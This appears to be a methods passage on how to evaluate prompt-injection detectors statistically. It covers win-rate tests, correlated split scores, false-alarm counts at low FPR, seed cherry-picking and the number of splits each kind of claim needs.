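Bouthillier and colleagues base their test on the share of runs in which method A beats method B. They call an improvement meaningful if A wins at least 75% of the time. Detecting a win rate of 75%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss, takes 29 runs of each method. Detecting a win rate of 60% would take 181.

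They also simulated how often common ways of comparing methods go wrong:

| Method of comparison | False improvements | Missed improvements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run each, with a fixed threshold | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, with the same threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of wins over 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging 50 runs misses more improvements than a single run does because the threshold for detecting an improvement is the size of a typical published one, about two SDs. A method that wins 75% of the time is better by only about one SD. Noise occasionally lifts such a method over the threshold in a single run, but averaging removes that noise, so the method almost never passes. A threshold based on the standard error would not have this problem.

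### Shared prompts and correlated scores

The usual standard error, s/√J for J splits, assumes that the scores are independent, but scores on the ID test sets are not, because all the splits draw on the same 992 prompts. Nadeau and Bengio worked out a correction for this case. Suppose J scores each have variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ.

1. The variance of their mean is v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).
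2. The sample variance, s², averages only v(1 − ρ), because whatever the scores have in common cancels when each is compared with their mean.
3. Combining the two, the variance of the mean is s²(1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)). The usual formula leaves out the second term.
4. The scores themselves do not reveal ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the test set's share of the data. With n₁ training examples and n₂ test examples, the variance becomes s²(1/J + n₂/n₁).

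With 694 training prompts, 149 test prompts and three splits, the bracket grows from 0.333 to 0.548, which makes the standard error 1.28 times as large (1.24 times if the validation prompts are counted as training data). For RoBERTa's ID macro-F1 of 0.954, the standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.026. Adding splits cannot bring the standard error below 0.46s, because it does not shrink the n₂/n₁ term.

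Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on 500 small datasets drawn from a letter-recognition collection, using a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They set each test to reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected it much more often than that, while the corrected test's rejection rate was usually close to 10% or slightly below.

The correction does not carry over to frozen test sets. It assumes that the error on a test item depends only on the item and the size of the training set, not on which examples the training set contains. On a frozen test set, that assumption would give every retrained detector the same score, so it leaves out the spread between splits on Akinrele and Gowda's OOD regimes.

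For the frozen regimes, s/√3 needs no correction if the claim is about redrawing splits from this one pool, because independently chosen seeds then give independent scores. If the claim is about newly collected training data, the scores are correlated again, because two training sets from this pool share about 70% of their prompts. A new pool would share few or none, so the observed spread understates how much scores would vary between pools.

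To roughly estimate the size of the error, suppose each training prompt raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, independently of the others. Scores from two splits of this pool would then have a correlation of 0.70. The SD between detectors trained on newly collected prompts would be 1.8 times the observed SD, and the standard error of a three-split mean would be 2.8 times the value given by the usual formula. Real detectors are more complicated, and the model ignores that a new pool would probably also draw on different sources.

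Another of Nadeau and Bengio's methods could replace this guess with a measurement. They split the data into two non-overlapping halves, run the whole experiment on each, and use the squared difference between the results to estimate the variance. They repeat this for five to ten different splits and average the estimates. A detector study could train on two separate sets of 496 prompts and test both detectors on the same frozen regimes. The estimate would apply to smaller training sets, so it would probably be somewhat too high.

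Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of the variance of K-fold cross-validation for every data distribution using the results of only one cross-validation. Those results do not contain enough information to separate the variance of the scores from their correlation. Any error bar on a five-fold result therefore depends on an assumption about how strongly the folds are correlated.

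### How many false alarms a low FPR allows

TPR at a low FPR is a coarse measure when there are few benign prompts. The table shows how many false alarms each of Akinrele and Gowda's test sets allows. The last column gives the range that would contain the true FPR of a nominal 1% threshold 95% of the time, for new benign prompts from the same source.

| Test set | Benign prompts | False alarms at 1% | False alarms at 5% | True FPR at nominal 1% |
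| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID test | 40 | 0 | 2 | 0.1% to 8.8% |
| Hard-negative | 339 | 3 | 16 | 0.3% to 2.6% |
| Primary | 384 | 3 | 19 | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| Standard injection | 1,993 | 19 | 99 | 0.6% to 1.5% |

On the ID test set, the threshold has to lie above all 40 benign scores. A new benign prompt has a one in 41 chance of scoring higher than all 40, so the average true FPR is 2.4%, not 1%.

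TF-IDF's ROC-AUC on the ID test sets was 0.896 ± 0.016, while its TPR at 1% FPR varied far more, at 0.276 ± 0.230. TF-IDF ranked the prompts almost the same way on every split, except for one or two benign prompts. For the threshold at 1% FPR to depend on at least ten benign prompts, a team needs a test set with at least 1,000 of them.

Coarseness does not explain DeBERTa's instability on the hard-negative regime. At 10% FPR, which permits 33 false alarms, its TPR was 0.643 ± 0.382, as unstable as at 5%. Its ROC-AUC, which uses every prompt and no threshold, was 0.878 ± 0.122, so the trained versions must have ranked the prompts very differently.

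### Standard splits or random ones?

Many benchmarks come with a standard split, a published division into training and test data that every team uses. This makes scores directly comparable, but a ranking may depend on that one split. Gorman and Bedrick argued in 2019 that researchers should compare systems on randomly generated splits. Søgaard and colleagues objected in 2021 that random splits also give optimistic results and poorly represent the data a deployed system will meet. Van der Goot pointed out the same year that teams overfit to development and test sets by repeatedly reusing them. He proposed separate sets for tuning a model and for comparing versions of it.

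Dhar and colleagues review all three papers and conclude that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Søgaard co-wrote the review, so it is not neutral, but its conclusion fits detectors well. Random training splits show whether a ranking depends on one division of the pool. Frozen tests from other sources show how well a detector performs on unfamiliar data, which a random split of one pool cannot do. Akinrele and Gowda's design uses both, so it meets the first two objections.

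The setup does not fully meet van der Goot's standard. The researchers kept the OOD regimes out of tuning, but if later teams choose their designs by the results on these same 5,432 prompts, the prompts will gradually stop being a fair test. Within each split, the researchers also used the same 149 validation prompts to choose both the checkpoint and the threshold. Separate sets would be cleaner, but with only 41 benign prompts to divide, each set would have very few of them.

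Bouthillier and colleagues recommend redrawing the test set too, because an improvement smaller than the sampling error of a fixed test set may not carry over to new data from the same source. Freezing a regime does not remove this risk.

### Choosing a lucky seed

Publishing one seed's result is more misleading if the researchers tried several seeds. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard measured how much they could gain by picking the best one. He trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each. The average accuracy was 90.02% with an SD of 0.23 points, but the worst seed scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, he fine-tuned three pretrained models with 50 seeds each, and the best and worst seeds differed by about 0.4 points. He says the computer vision community would widely accept gaps of this size as real improvements.

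Researchers can benefit from a lucky seed without deliberately searching for one. They usually change a method many times before publishing it, and each change that makes no real difference still amounts to another random draw. Reviewers then favour the papers with the highest scores. Picard notes that major vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, about the number of seeds he tried. He claims only that many published results are probably overstated, not that the methods fail to work.

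His CIFAR-10 models only matched the best accuracy of 2016, and he expects better training to shrink the spread but not eliminate it. Jordan's experiments, also on CIFAR-10, count against his inference that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Runs that did better on one half of the test images did hardly any better on the other half, so a lucky seed mostly inflates the published score without producing a better model.

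Luck can affect detectors' reported scores more than those of these image classifiers, because detectors' OOD scores vary more. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will on average be 1.5 SDs above the mean. That would add 0.08 to RoBERTa's macro-F1 on the hard-negative regime. Publishing only the best of DeBERTa's three splits would have raised its reported detection rate on that regime from 60% to at least 81%.

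The remedy is to choose the seeds before seeing any results and to publish all of them. Picard recommends varying the seeds, and the data splits if possible, and reporting the average, SD, minimum and maximum. With three splits, printing all three scores takes no more space than printing those four statistics.

### The cost of more splits

At the speed of Akinrele and Gowda's laptop rerun, thirty splits would take about 20 hours, if their timing includes the fine-tuning. For small detectors, it is therefore hard to defend the main objection to more splits, that many researchers lack the computing resources.

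For larger models, the search for good training settings often takes the most compute. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated a procedure that saves compute by reusing one search for all runs, and their win-rate test still kept false and missed improvements at reasonable levels. A team can therefore search once, reuse the settings on every split, and report that it did so.

Neither reply helps a team that can train a large model only once. Picard accepts that a single result is better than none. He draws a comparison with physics, where researchers announce first results quickly and others later confirm or refute them, but complains that this follow-up rarely happens in deep learning. A team with one run can still make a well-supported claim about the model it trained. Publishing the seeds, splits and test files would let others with more computing power test the recipe.

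### Which design supports which claim

The numbers of splits in the table follow from the calculations above. All the designs except the first assume seeds chosen in advance.

| Claim | Minimum design | Figures to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code still gives the published result | One rerun with the same seed, data, software and hardware | Both scores, the seed, software versions and checksums of the data |
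| This trained detector catches a given share of attacks in this regime | One split and one frozen test set, with at least 1,000 benign prompts for a 1% FPR | The TPR with an interval for test-item error, and the number of false alarms allowed |
| The recipe gives unstable results | Two splits, if their scores on the same frozen test differ by more than the claimed tolerance | Both scores |
| The recipe gives stable results on this pool | At least 10 splits on a frozen test, and preferably 30 | Every score, the mean, the SD with its interval, the minimum and the maximum |
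| Bad splits are rare | 29 splits without a failure for "under 10%", or 59 for "under 5%" | The definition of a failure, set in advance, and the number of failures |
| Detector A beats detector B in this regime | Three shared splits for a very large gap; 29 to detect a win rate of 75% | The difference on each split, the share of wins and the number of detectors compared |
| The spread comes from the data and not from the training seed | At least 10 splits with two or more training seeds each | Every score, labelled by split and seed, and both variance components |
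| The result would hold for newly collected training data | Several separately collected pools, tested on the same frozen regimes | The score for each pool, and how the pools differ |
| The result would hold for other kinds of attack | Several frozen regimes from different sources | The score for each regime, and how the researchers chose the regimes |
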